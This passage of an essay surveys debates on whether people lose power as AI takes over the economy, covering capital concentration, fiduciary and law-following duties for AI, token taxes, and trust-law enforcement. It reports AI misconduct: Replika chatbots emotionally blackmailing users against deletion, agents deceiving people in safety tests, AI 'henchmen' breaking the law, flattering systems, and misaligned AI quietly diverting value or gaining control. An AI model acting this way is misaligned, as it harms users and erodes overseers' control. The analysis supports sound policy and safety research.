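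Capital is already far more concentrated than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate it at well above 0.9 for share ownership. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%.

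People in the poorer half of the population hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy. Little of its value is in the land, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Small investors are also often shut out of the fastest-growing companies. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this partly to the growing value of secret technology, which only large investors can afford to examine.

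New fortunes used to dilute old ones, because a founder without much money could become rich. People could no longer get rich this way if the founders were AI systems that investors own. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which was to bring modern equipment to workers who lacked it. Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save more, inequality would keep rising.

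Whether owners can keep control hardly matters to the many people who own almost nothing, because they would need redistribution from the start. Trammell and Patel think this would be easier in one respect, because the state would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to make them work. But capital can escape taxes more easily than workers can, and a robot factory does not need skilled workers nearby. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries put all new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

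The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will remain the main owners. He argues that AI systems will end up with all the capital if they are allowed to own it, and will find it hard to do business if they are not. He worries less about inequality itself than Trammell and Patel do, because a tiny tax on such a rich economy could keep everyone in luxury. But he points out that payments to people with no leverage are charity, so whoever holds power has to want to make them.

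### Whether owners would notice in time

Tom Davidson, co-author of the 2020 essay on principal-agent models, doubts that people as a whole would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy should push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. And people could have AI systems invest for them. This directly answers Millidge, since a landlord whose adviser understood cotton mills would have known what rent to charge.

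Kulveit replied that all of this depends on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. The state already does both, but people who live on property have more to lose if it stops. A pensioner whose savings disappear may starve, while a worker can earn more money. Good advice is also of limited use to people the law bars from investing. Another commenter pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. But such laws would keep out most AI systems as well, so they favour well-connected investors.

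Davidson also expects people with money to control culture, because they pay for it. If AI products exploited some people, others would see them doing badly and copy those who were flourishing instead. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want in the first place, and that influence does not require money. His example was anonymous accounts that influence right-wing debate in America but are run by people in India and Pakistan who earn very little. Davidson replied that people would still own the AI systems producing the culture. But that may not help the audience much, since people already make money from clickbait.

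Davidson accepts that governments might neglect citizens they no longer need, but he does not see how the leaders themselves would lose power. A few dozen people run the most important states and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree to stop.

Kulveit thinks this overstates how much power comes with high office. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. An AI system built to serve a ministry might be loyal to the ministry rather than to the minister, who would be left to approve whatever it proposed. One commenter objected that English kings did not just drift out of power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. The objection is right about how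 the kings lost power, so the case is poor evidence for a peaceful drift. It is still good evidence that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

Leaders also have to act on good advice. They often choose bad advisers now, and some might understand a warning but ignore it because they accept the trade. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a ruler who is content to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over. Rivals who cared more about the distant future would have to match this ruler's short-term gains or fall behind. Even if all the leaders wanted to stop, they might fail to agree on how to divide the benefits.

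Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In his story, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop selling truthful ones because those make the companies look bad. Soon even the companies' own staff have no truthful AI to consult. A minority still wants the truth, but it owns less than 1% of the world's wealth and loses every vote. He found this story more convincing than he had expected. Still, he thinks employees would want truthful systems for their own use, and that systems trained to be accurate where people can check them may be accurate elsewhere too. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of the people it should serve.

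People might resist long before any of this was complete. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organised opposition. Just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to, the expectation of losing control to AI could set off a political struggle. Davidson similarly argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. Both points are strongest for the early years, because automation would gradually weaken people's means of resistance, which are striking, voting and refusing orders. A society that waited for unmistakable proof might have few of them left.

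### Which steps require misaligned AI

Much of the argument would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A government with obedient AI systems could neglect citizens whose taxes it did not need. Shares would still belong mostly to the rich, and many of today's owners would still miss out on the new industries. In all these cases, however, what some people lost would go to other people.

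Control passes from humans to AI systems only if the systems keep some of it for themselves or people give it to them. Misaligned systems could keep it without openly seeking power. In one of Davidson's scenarios, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they produce to their own ends. Millidge's point about managers also depends on some misalignment, because a manager who wanted exactly what the shareholders wanted could know far more than they do without harming them.

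It is harder to say whether people would give control to systems that were not misaligned. Kulveit's co-author thinks competition could push them into it, as when a ruler trades the distant future for a century of power. Davidson replies that such a ruler could hand control to a system that represented human interests, and would then give up very little.

Kulveit and Davidson also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit would call a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI systems met that standard. But a system can meet it while serving only its developer and the developer's customers, and people with no job or savings may be neither owners nor customers.

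## The case for loyal agents and the case for political control

Some lawyers and computer scientists want to give AI systems, or the companies that run them, a legal duty to the people who depend on them. Grace Brown's conservator already owed her such a duty, so supporters of these proposals have to explain why the duty would work better for AI. Other writers trust agents less and want people to use the law to claim a share of what AI produces, and to do so while governments still need them.

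### Duties for the companies behind AI systems

Lawyers, doctors and trustees all owe fiduciary duties. Boine's draft paper *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (2023) uses the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's account of what they have in common: they offer a useful service that takes expertise, clients have to hand them property or power, this exposes the clients to harm, and monitoring the work would cost the clients too much. Boine argues that companies running chatbots and recommendation algorithms fit this description.

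The main fiduciary duties are care and loyalty. Care means doing the work competently, and courts usually look for an injury before finding a breach. Loyalty means putting the client's interests first, and a fiduciary can breach this duty without injuring anyone. Boine's example is the American retailer Target, which worked out from its data that certain customers were pregnant. The customers disliked getting coupons that gave this away, so Target hid those coupons among irrelevant ones for things like wine glasses. US law allows this, but a duty of loyalty would forbid it.

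Boine thinks courts would struggle to enforce such a duty against AI companies, because in many states a breach of loyalty has to be intentional. Chatbots on the companion app Replika started romances with users and used emotional blackmail to stop them deleting the app, but the chief executive said the company had never intended this. Boine therefore wants Congress to pass a statute and let an agency set measurable standards of loyalty, carry out surprise audits and impose fines.

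Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), thinks courts can start applying fiduciary duties to AI without a statute. An earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" never took hold in law. Marks argues that this is because platforms have no defined purpose and their users neither delegate much to them nor trust them as a patient trusts a doctor. Companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, roles that do involve a defined purpose, delegation and trust. Whether a duty arises would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how far people rely on it. A chatbot could even create the duty through what it tells a user, but the company that deployed it would be responsible, even if its terms of service included a disclaimer.

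Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, doubt that judges will go this far. They point out that agency law requires the client to control the agent directly, so they want a statute that starts with sectors such as health and finance. Marks relies on a more general test of trust, and both accounts could be right. A court might find that a company owed loyalty to someone who had confided in its therapy chatbot for a year, but not to someone who had used its software to book a hotel.

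Lawsuits alone would not keep agents loyal. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine an AI agent that books an expensive hotel with ties to its developer and never mentions cheaper ones with better reviews. The customer would not notice, and would have lost too little to sue. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would require providers of such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and would forbid agents to benefit at the user's expense.

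Genasci Smith and colleagues place the duty on companies because software has no assets to pay a judgment. This makes sense today, but it protects people only while each system has a company behind it with something to lose and there is a regulator willing to act, which Brown did not have.

The duties also leave out many of the people who would need them most. On Marks's account, a company owes loyalty only to the people who use its system, and only within the scope of what the system took on for them. Boine adds society at large as a secondary beneficiary, but companies would owe it little more than a duty not to cause harm. Boine also favours paid subscriptions, because a company that depends on its customers' fees has a reason to keep them happy. But paying fees is a form of economic leverage that people with no income would lack, and anyone who could not afford an AI adviser would not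 benefit from its loyalty.

### What a loyal system would have to work out

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) turns these duties into a procedure for engineers and auditors. The designer first identifies the setting in which the system works and the people it should serve, then finds out what those people's interests are and combines them where they conflict. These steps must come before anyone can check whether the system is loyal to those interests and careful in pursuing them.

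Loyalty can mean obeying someone's instructions or pursuing their best interests. Benthall and Shekman choose best interests, because nobody can give complete instructions to a complex system. For example, an email provider might keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted one by mistake. But this standard gives the agent a lot of discretion, and the agent could overrule the person it serves by claiming to know what is best for them, as a guardian can with a ward.

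It's hard to infer interests from behaviour, because the same choice can have many explanations. Suppose a pensioner takes $100 today instead of $120 in a year. A system could infer that she gives next year's money less than 83% of the weight of today's (100 divided by 120). But she might have an urgent bill, or have made a mistake. Each explanation calls for different advice. Benthall and Shekman would combine evidence from behaviour with stated preferences, measures of well-being and legal standards. They also suggest that a system might advise people as if they were more patient than their choices imply, much as a financial adviser encourages clients to save.

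A system that serves many people has to weigh their interests against each other, and every method of doing this has problems. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any voting rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings, either one voter decides everything, only two outcomes can ever win, or voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. The law sets a lower standard than perfection for fiduciaries with several beneficiaries. They must be impartial, which means they may not favour themselves or their friends, but they need not treat everyone equally. A fund serving millions could give some people much less than others without breaking this duty.

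Benthall and Shekman's procedure leaves open whom AI should serve, because the answer depends on the law and the setting. They note that designers build most AI today mainly to benefit whoever deploys it, and that under Delaware law, company directors answer chiefly to shareholders. An engineer could follow every step of the procedure and build a system perfectly loyal to shareholders.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

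O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would impose duties on the AI system itself, partly because they worry about systems that are too loyal. An "AI henchman" serves its principal faithfully and will break the law when the benefit outweighs the risk of getting caught. In one scenario, AI agents called Cyber SEAL Team Six carry out an order that a human soldier would have a duty to disobey. They hack a candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board.

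A law-following system would also be loyal, but it would refuse to break important laws for its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate particular laws into code, as legal scholars once imagined, because language models can read statutes and court decisions themselves. The systems would have legal duties but would not need rights, unlike a young child, who has legal protection but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and that people may be tempted to give AI agents rights once the agents become important.

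They prefer law to ethics as the limit on loyalty because a company's staff would choose the ethics, whereas elected legislatures make the law and courts settle disputes about its meaning. They would hold people liable for harm done by AI systems that break the law, but they do not think this would be enough, because capable systems may hide what they do and governments are often immune from lawsuits. They would therefore also require someone to show that an AI agent follows the law before it could take on sensitive government work.

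If law-following AI worked, it would address part of the worry about gradual disempowerment, because the machines that replaced officials and soldiers would accept election results. But it would protect people less well against rulers who can change the law than against those who break it, because it would carry out bad laws as faithfully as good ones. If a legislature lawfully cut everyone's income or raised taxes until people had to sell their homes, no human official would be there to delay the plan or leak it.

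O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably. In tests the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, agents took unauthorised actions, including attempts to deceive real people, in 19 of 122 cases (Genasci Smith et al.). Kolt (2026) warns that the usual remedies for disloyal agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret.

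### Whether to count on AI systems caring

Dwarkesh Patel, who wants AI systems to accept property law and taxes, thinks it naive to rely on their goodwill, because every AI system ever built would have to love humanity enough to hand over its surplus voluntarily. He argues that if Peru wanted a good deal with China, it would reward China for keeping the deal and penalize it for breaking it, rather than try to make Xi Jinping and every later Chinese leader fall in love with Peru.

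Jan Kulveit replied that this was partly a straw man. He also defended the aim, saying it is obviously a good idea to get AI systems to care about what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. He added that the technical problem is hardly solved.

Patel's comparison leaves out that developers train their AI systems, whereas Peru cannot shape the character of Chinese leaders. It also assumes that the weaker side has something to offer or withhold. Peru does, but people without leverage would need somebody else to supply rewards or penalties. Patel's advice therefore suits the early years of automation better than the later ones. His point about time is stronger, because training would have to succeed with every new generation of systems, and AI systems might eventually be doing the training.

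The fiduciary proposals rely on the threat of fines and lawsuits against companies, not on affection. NYU Law's *AI and agency law* presents enforceable fiduciary duties as a way to prevent catastrophic risks in the long term. But a fine deters a company only if the state is willing to collect it, so people would still need some influence over the state.

### Securing a claim while people still have leverage

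Myerson approaches the problem from politics. He says economists' long-standing argument, that the winners from new technology gain more than the losers lose, is less persuasive when nobody knows whether the winners will compensate the losers. He also fears that AI will concentrate global power and so undermine vital political institutions unless people reinforce their local foundations.

His forecast that office workers will move into local jobs suggests why local politics might matter. He thinks the jobs most at risk are those that people could do from home during the covid pandemic. If he is right, the people whose work was still needed would mostly be needed in their own towns and districts, where they could probably bargain for longer than with a national government or a global company.

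Myerson would also tax AI to subsidize education. If employers pay less for human intelligence, people have less reason to acquire it. Employers also have less reason to train staff, who can use their new skills to demand higher wages. He thinks the subsidies would matter most where so many jobs have disappeared that children grow up without seeing adults do the kinds of work they might do themselves. Education would help people keep their leverage while employers still wanted educated workers. After that, it could help them follow politics and check accounts, but it would not help them bargain.

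*Position* proposes a more specific tax on AI use. AI companies commonly bill customers by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and a token tax would add a percentage, such as 10%, to the bill. The country where people used the AI would collect the tax, so countries with no AI companies of their own would also receive revenue. AI companies could misreport how many tokens they sold, so the cloud providers that run the models would check the counts. If they could not verify a count, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system from the inside.

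Governments would need new revenue because automation shrinks the amount they can raise from wages. *Position* takes a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour could raise, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when capital owners receive 40% of income, just under 10% when they receive 90%, and about 1% when they receive 99%.

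A token tax could replace the lost revenue without restoring citizens' leverage, because a government funded by token taxes would need its citizens' work no more than one funded by oil. Even if a government passed the tax early, as *Position* urges, a later one could repeal it or keep the money, and would have little reason not to. The tax would therefore have to come with a safeguard that is harder to undo than an ordinary law.

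The proposal also assumes that people will still account for most consumption. It would tax only final use, so companies would pay no tax on AI services they buy from each other. Korinek and Lockwood describe a later stage in which AI systems consume resources as well as produce them, and governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. *Position* sets that stage aside as an extreme forecast, although people would have the least leverage then.

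Kulveit doubts that political control can outlast economic power. He argues that people could rely on a state to redistribute AI wealth only if they kept a very large influence over it, and that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent. He cites the European aristocracy in support. He made this argument in an online discussion rather than in a survey of cases, and few groups have ever lost all their economic power. But if he is right, Patel's plan also has a problem, because it depends on such redistribution.

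Political control and loyal agents also depend on each other. Voters can direct a state run by AI officials only if those officials obey the law, but that obedience won't protect people who can no longer influence the law.

### Where the four positions part

Hanson and Assadi expect property law to protect people, while Kulveit and Millidge expect ownership without power to erode. Boine, Marks, and O'Keefe and colleagues would rely on duties, and Myerson and the token tax proposal would rely on the state. Much of the disagreement is about how institutions behave, and human history offers some evidence on that.

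The fiduciary proposals assume that a duty can bind an agent even when the beneficiary cannot monitor it, because a court or regulator will. Kulveit's argument implies that these enforcers will lose interest in protecting people whom nobody needs. Trust law is a good place to look for an answer, because it has dealt with absent, unborn and incapable beneficiaries for centuries.

People might also pool their claims on AI wealth in a large fund, so that each person wouldn't have to pick the right investments. Millidge's point about shareholders suggests that the managers would end up controlling the fund. Fiduciary lawyers would expect duties of loyalty and impartiality to restrain the managers, while a state-run fund would depend on voters to restrain them. Pension funds already hold money for millions of people who seldom check on it.

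People who cannot complain at all are the hardest test for any arrangement that relies on someone objecting, as property law and elections largely do. A truly loyal agent would act without a complaint, but nobody can count on having one. Guardianship records show how often agents and courts fail these people.

Assadi and his critics disagree about whether legal title is worth much without the power to defend it. O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following AI systems would respect title for as long as the law did. We can look for evidence in what has usually happened to the wealth of groups that had no power.

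The case for political control fails if votes stop influencing a government once it no longer needs the voters, as Kulveit fears. Studies of what happened when poor people and other excluded groups gained the vote provide some evidence on this, although most of those people still worked.

AI representatives might make up for much of what people lack. Tom Davidson expects people to have AI systems that invest and advise on their behalf, and such systems could also audit trustees, file complaints and read draft laws. If they were loyal and capable enough, they would make nearly every other protection easier to enforce. But people would first have to know that their representatives were loyal, which would be hard to judge in agents more capable than themselves. Experiments in which AI agents act for people against other AI agents can at least measure how well today's systems represent people.

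## Whether trustees' duties can be enforced for beneficiaries who cannot watch

Suppose a widow wants her $1 million to support her son for the rest of his life and then to go to his children. Two of them are small, and he may have more. She can transfer the money to a bank as trustee. The bank becomes the legal owner and can buy and sell investments in its own name, but it must use the money for the family, and the bank's own creditors cannot claim it. The widow is the settlor of the trust, and her son and grandchildren are the beneficiaries.

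When a bank is the trustee for someone's grandchildren, the grandchildren depend on it much as people without economic leverage would depend on AI systems. They have nothing the bank needs, they know less about investment than it does, and some of them may not have been born yet.

### What a trustee owes

Like other fiduciaries, the bank owes loyalty and care. The duty of care, which trust law calls prudence, requires the bank to take the care that a sensible person would take with their own property. The bank must also keep accounts and tell the beneficiaries enough about the trust for them to protect their interests. Courts have added narrower rules, such as requiring trustees to keep trust money apart from their own and collect debts owed to the trust. *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff, 2004) explains that narrow rules make a beneficiary's case simpler. A grandchild who can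 show that the bank mixed the trust's money with its own does not have to argue about what a loyal bank would have done.

The strictest rule forbids self-dealing. If a bank serving as trustee buys a building from the trust, a beneficiary can ask a court to undo the sale without showing that the price was too low, and a fair price is no defense. American lawyers call this the no-further-inquiry rule. It helps beneficiaries because they can seldom prove what an honest sale would have fetched, whereas the buyer's identity is easier to prove. Sitkoff quotes a description of such duties as "substitutes for monitoring by the directly interested parties".

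The no-further-inquiry rule has exceptions. The settlor can permit a transaction in advance, beneficiaries who know the facts can agree to it, and a court can approve it. In a case like Grace Brown's, where the company of the conservator's husband charged roughly the market rate, that price would not excuse a trustee, but a judge's approval could. How strict the rule is therefore depends on how strict the judge is.

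When a trustee breaks a duty, a court can remove the trustee. It can also impose a surcharge, which makes the trustee replace the trust's losses from its own funds. Or it can order disgorgement, which makes the trustee hand over any profit it made, even if the trust lost nothing. A settlor can relax many duties in the trust document but cannot authorise the trustee to act in bad faith. Courts often refuse to enforce a clause that excuses the trustee from liability unless the settlor knew about and understood it.

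### Why suing works better for families than for shareholders

Beneficiaries usually cannot sell their interest in a trust and find it hard to replace the trustee, so they rely mainly on the threat of a lawsuit to enforce the trustee's duties. Under the traditional American rule, once the person who created the trust has given up the power to revoke it, only the beneficiaries have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, to sue the trustee for breaching those duties. Sitkoff thinks this is because they are the ones who gain or lose from how well the trustee manages the money. The trustee's fee and the claims of anyone who trades with it are mostly fixed in advance.

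He argues that lawsuits control trustees better than they control company managers because a trust usually has few beneficiaries, each with a lot at stake. A shareholder with a tiny part of a large company has little reason to investigate, and when shareholders do sue, their lawyers often have more to gain than they do. Courts have held many trustees liable for carelessness but almost never the managers of a public company, although the law also holds managers to a looser standard. If people pooled their claims on AI wealth in one enormous fund, as workers do in a pension fund, each would have as little reason to investigate or sue as a small shareholder does.

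Tritt (2011), in *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, objects that Sitkoff treats families too much like firms. It is unclear whose agent a trustee is. Sitkoff replies, in effect, that the trustee is an agent of both the settlor and the beneficiaries, and that the settlor's instructions come first. But Tritt points out that a settlor who has given the property away no longer controls the trustee, and that beneficiaries receive a gift without bargaining for anything.

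Many trustees are relatives who work for nothing. Tritt imagines a man of moderate means who asks his sister to look after his child's inheritance. It would be odd to assume she is self-interested, and Tritt, who has practised in the field, has seen many individual trustees waive their fees. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it also limits what the record of trust law can show, because if the sister is honest out of love for the child, her honesty is no evidence that legal duties work. The behaviour of a bank that has never met the family is better evidence of how an AI trustee might behave.

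Tritt also argues that beneficiaries who receive less than they would like have not necessarily lost anything. A bride asks her guests for cash, and a friend gives her a $40 gravy bowl instead, perhaps because he worries that she would spend the cash on drugs. She may have preferred the money, but he never owed it to her. Similarly, an environmentalist who sets up a trust can tell the trustee to invest only in companies she approves of, even if this leaves her descendants poorer. If AI wealth were put in trust to protect people, those people could insist that the trustee follow the terms, but not that the terms be generous.

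### Beneficiaries who cannot sue

Unborn grandchildren cannot complain, and small children need an adult to notice that something is wrong. In the widow's family that adult would be her son, whose interests differ from theirs. If the bank put everything into high-interest bonds, he would receive more each year and they would probably inherit less. The bank has a duty to be impartial, but only the son could object, and he would be benefiting. A court can appoint someone to speak for children and the unborn, though usually only after somebody has started a case.

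Other beneficiaries cannot enforce a trustee's duties because they do not know the trust exists. Several US states, including Delaware, allow "silent" trusts, in which the settlor tells the trustee to keep a beneficiary uninformed for a time, perhaps until age 30. Parents often choose them because they fear that children who expect money will not work. The trustee still owes the beneficiary loyalty and prudence. The settlor can name someone else to receive the trustee's reports, but this helps only if that person reads them.

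A new trustee might catch what the beneficiaries missed. The law generally requires trustees to check what their predecessors did and recover anything missing. But Sitkoff notes that many professionally drafted trusts waive this duty, because otherwise few people would agree to replace another trustee.

Beneficiaries who discover a breach may still find suing too expensive, because trustees can often pay their lawyers from the trust. Suppose a bank acting as trustee has wrongly taken $100,000 from a trust that five grandchildren share equally, and one of them thinks she has a 60% chance of winning it back. Her share would be $20,000, which is worth $12,000 at those odds. If she loses, the trust will pay the bank's $50,000 legal bill. Her share of that is $10,000, or $4,000 at a 40% chance of losing. Before she pays her own lawyer, the case is therefore worth $8,000 to her, compared with $40,000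 to a sole beneficiary.

Courts can order the trust to pay a beneficiary's lawyer, which encourages good claims but also some bad ones. Sitkoff observes that the beneficiaries often end up paying both sides' lawyers. Cheap legal help from AI systems could make many more cases affordable, but it would not help a beneficiary who did not know the trust existed.

### How large the penalty has to be

These obstacles matter because a trustee who expects to escape notice needs a much stronger deterrent. Suppose a trustee can take an amount *G* and will be caught with probability *p*. If the only consequence of being caught is having to return the money, the trustee keeps *G* with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise ends up no worse off than before.

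Now add a penalty *F* on top of repayment. The trustee's expected gain is *G*(1 − *p*) − *pF*, so stealing stops paying on average only when

*F* > *G*(1 − *p*) / *p*

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed on top of repayment |
|---|---|
| 90% | more than 0.11*G* |
| 50% | more than *G* |
| 10% | more than 9*G* |
| 1% | more than 99*G* |

To deter a calculating trustee who has a 10% chance of being caught taking $100,000, the penalty must exceed $900,000, on top of returning the money. Surcharge and disgorgement mostly make up the trust's loss or take back the trustee's gain, so on their own they deter a calculating trustee only if detection is nearly certain.

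Trustees usually have other penalties to fear, including prison and the loss of future business. A bank that looks after thousands of families could lose far more from a scandal than it gained by stealing from one of them. But the threat of losing business depends on other customers being able to take their money elsewhere, and they may be less able to do so in an economy that AI systems run.

A court also cannot collect more than a trustee has. If the trustee's own wealth is *W*, and losing it is the worst that can happen, stealing an amount *G* is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught, *p*, is greater than *G*/(*G* + *W*). For a trustee with savings of $500,000 who could steal $1 million, that chance would have to be more than two-thirds. This kind of penalty could not deter an AI system that owned nothing.

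Raising the chance of detection is often easier than raising the penalty. If the chance rises from 10% to 50%, the necessary penalty falls from nine times the sum taken to just over that sum. Regular accounts help beneficiaries discover a theft, and the no-further-inquiry rule helps them prove it. A silent trust has the opposite effect. The formula leaves out conscience and assumes that the trustee is indifferent to risk, so many people would stay honest with much smaller penalties. It is also of little use for careless trustees, who do not weigh their chances of being caught.

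### Whether trustees respond to the law

In *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2005) give evidence that professional trustees do pay attention to their duties. They studied a change in the duty of prudence. Under the old "prudent man" rule, American law favoured safe investments such as government bonds and discouraged trustees from "speculation" in shares. The new "prudent investor" rule required them to consider the portfolio as a whole and to choose risks that suited the particular trust.

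Schanzenbach and Sitkoff used data on states and trust institutions from 1986 to 1997 and found that after a state adopted the new rule, trust institutions held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their assets in shares and correspondingly less in safe investments. In a $1 million trust, that would mean moving $15,000 to $45,000 into shares.

The effect is modest, but any effect is surprising. Settlors could already write their own investment instructions, so in principle a new standard rule should have changed nothing for families who knew what they wanted. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff think the rule mattered because trustees have their own interests and because courts did not reliably enforce instructions that departed from the old rule. If they are right, the standard duties matter a good deal to beneficiaries who never had a chance to negotiate.

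The study is weaker evidence that the law can stop trustees from enriching themselves. The new rule gave trustees more freedom, which many probably welcomed, and anyone who saw the accounts could tell whether they had used it. Obeying a law against theft means forgoing money, and a trustee who hides a theft may never be caught.

### Trusts that have no one to enforce them

A private trust normally must have a beneficiary whom a court can identify. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that this rule was meant to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, and was never a theory about whose welfare matters.

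The law now permits trusts for pets and for the upkeep of frozen human remains, and Crawford thinks it most likely permits a trust to maintain an AI companion forever. None of these beneficiaries can sue a trustee. Crawford warns that by putting the settlor's wishes ahead of protection for beneficiaries, the law leaves trustees with more power. To compensate, she would impose stricter duties and more oversight, and would limit how long such trusts can last and how much property they can hold.

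Charitable trusts have lacked an identifiable beneficiary for much longer. They must serve a purpose such as education or the relief of poverty, and the law treats a pupil with a scholarship as a means of benefiting the public, not as a beneficiary who can sue. Enforcement traditionally falls to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, whom voters usually elect. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes how little enforcement takes place. American charities held about $2.4 trillion, but most attorneys general assigned few lawyers, if any, to supervise them. Press scandals prompted investigations, but the annual reports that charities file seldom did.

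Kulveit's argument would predict neglect, since an elected official gains little from helping people who cannot help in return. But in the case Klick and Sitkoff study, the attorney general took a keen interest.

### The chocolate company and the school

Milton Hershey founded a chocolate company in Pennsylvania and a trust to pay for a boarding school for poor children. By the mid-2000s, the trust was worth about $8.8 billion and the school had roughly 1,700 pupils. More than half of the trust's money was in the chocolate company, so a bad decade for the chocolate business could have hurt the school badly. Trust law normally requires trustees to spread their investments to avoid this risk.

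In July 2002 the trustees decided to sell their controlling stake, partly because an investigation by the attorney general's office had led them to consider diversifying. When the news broke on 25 July, the company's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day. But people in the town of Hershey expected a buyer to close the old factory, so they organised a campaign called "Derail the Sale".

The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. He came out against the sale, as did his opponent, and on 4 September he obtained an injunction to stop it. His office argued that the ultimate beneficiary of any charitable trust was the public, which would include the people who stood to lose their jobs. The trustees replied that the public was meant to benefit from the school, not from the trust's holdings.

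Two weeks later the trustees met to consider the bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. The chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every offer, and the next day the shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00.

Klick and Sitkoff estimated how the shares would have moved with the rest of the market and attributed the difference from their actual movement to the news. By this method, the planned sale raised the company's value by more than 25%, and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They put the loss to shareholders at about $2.7 billion. The trust owned roughly 30% of the shares, and its part of the loss was about $850 million, which equals 15% of the trust's value in 2002, or $67,000 for every resident of Hershey.

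Even after the fall, the shares were worth more than they had been before news of the sale, so the shareholders lost a gain they had briefly expected. Klick and Sitkoff accept that a buyer might have been willing to overpay. In that case, the buyer's shareholders kept part of the $2.7 billion, and society as a whole lost less than the full amount. The trust's income had always covered the school's expenses, so its pupils may not have gone without anything. Children whom a richer school could have admitted are more likely to have lost out.

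Fisher's intervention still does not look like a defence of the school. Hershey's residents could vote and protest in large numbers, while the pupils were children and nobody knew who the future pupils would be. In his campaign advertisements, Fisher said he had saved more than 6,000 jobs. He lost the election, but the seven trustees who had wanted to go ahead with the sale left the board, and Pennsylvania passed a law directing charitable trustees to consider how such decisions affect the local community. The school's former pupils tried to hold the trustees to account, but their attempt ended in 2006, when the state's supreme court confirmed that they had no standing.

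So an enforcer can be active and still fail the beneficiary by using its powers for people who have more to offer it. The Hershey case is only one example, and an unusually political one, but people who relied on an attorney general to protect their share of AI wealth would have reason to worry about which other groups the attorney general needed to please.

### A charity whose beneficiary is humanity

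OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation meant to benefit humanity. It was not set up as a trust, but the law on supervising charitable corporations grew out of the law of charitable trusts and raises the same enforcement problem. In Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. California's attorney general also has authority over the company, which is based in San Francisco.

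In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Nobody had standing to challenge this merely by being human, but people could ask an attorney general to challenge it. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had seriously misunderstood its charitable focus.

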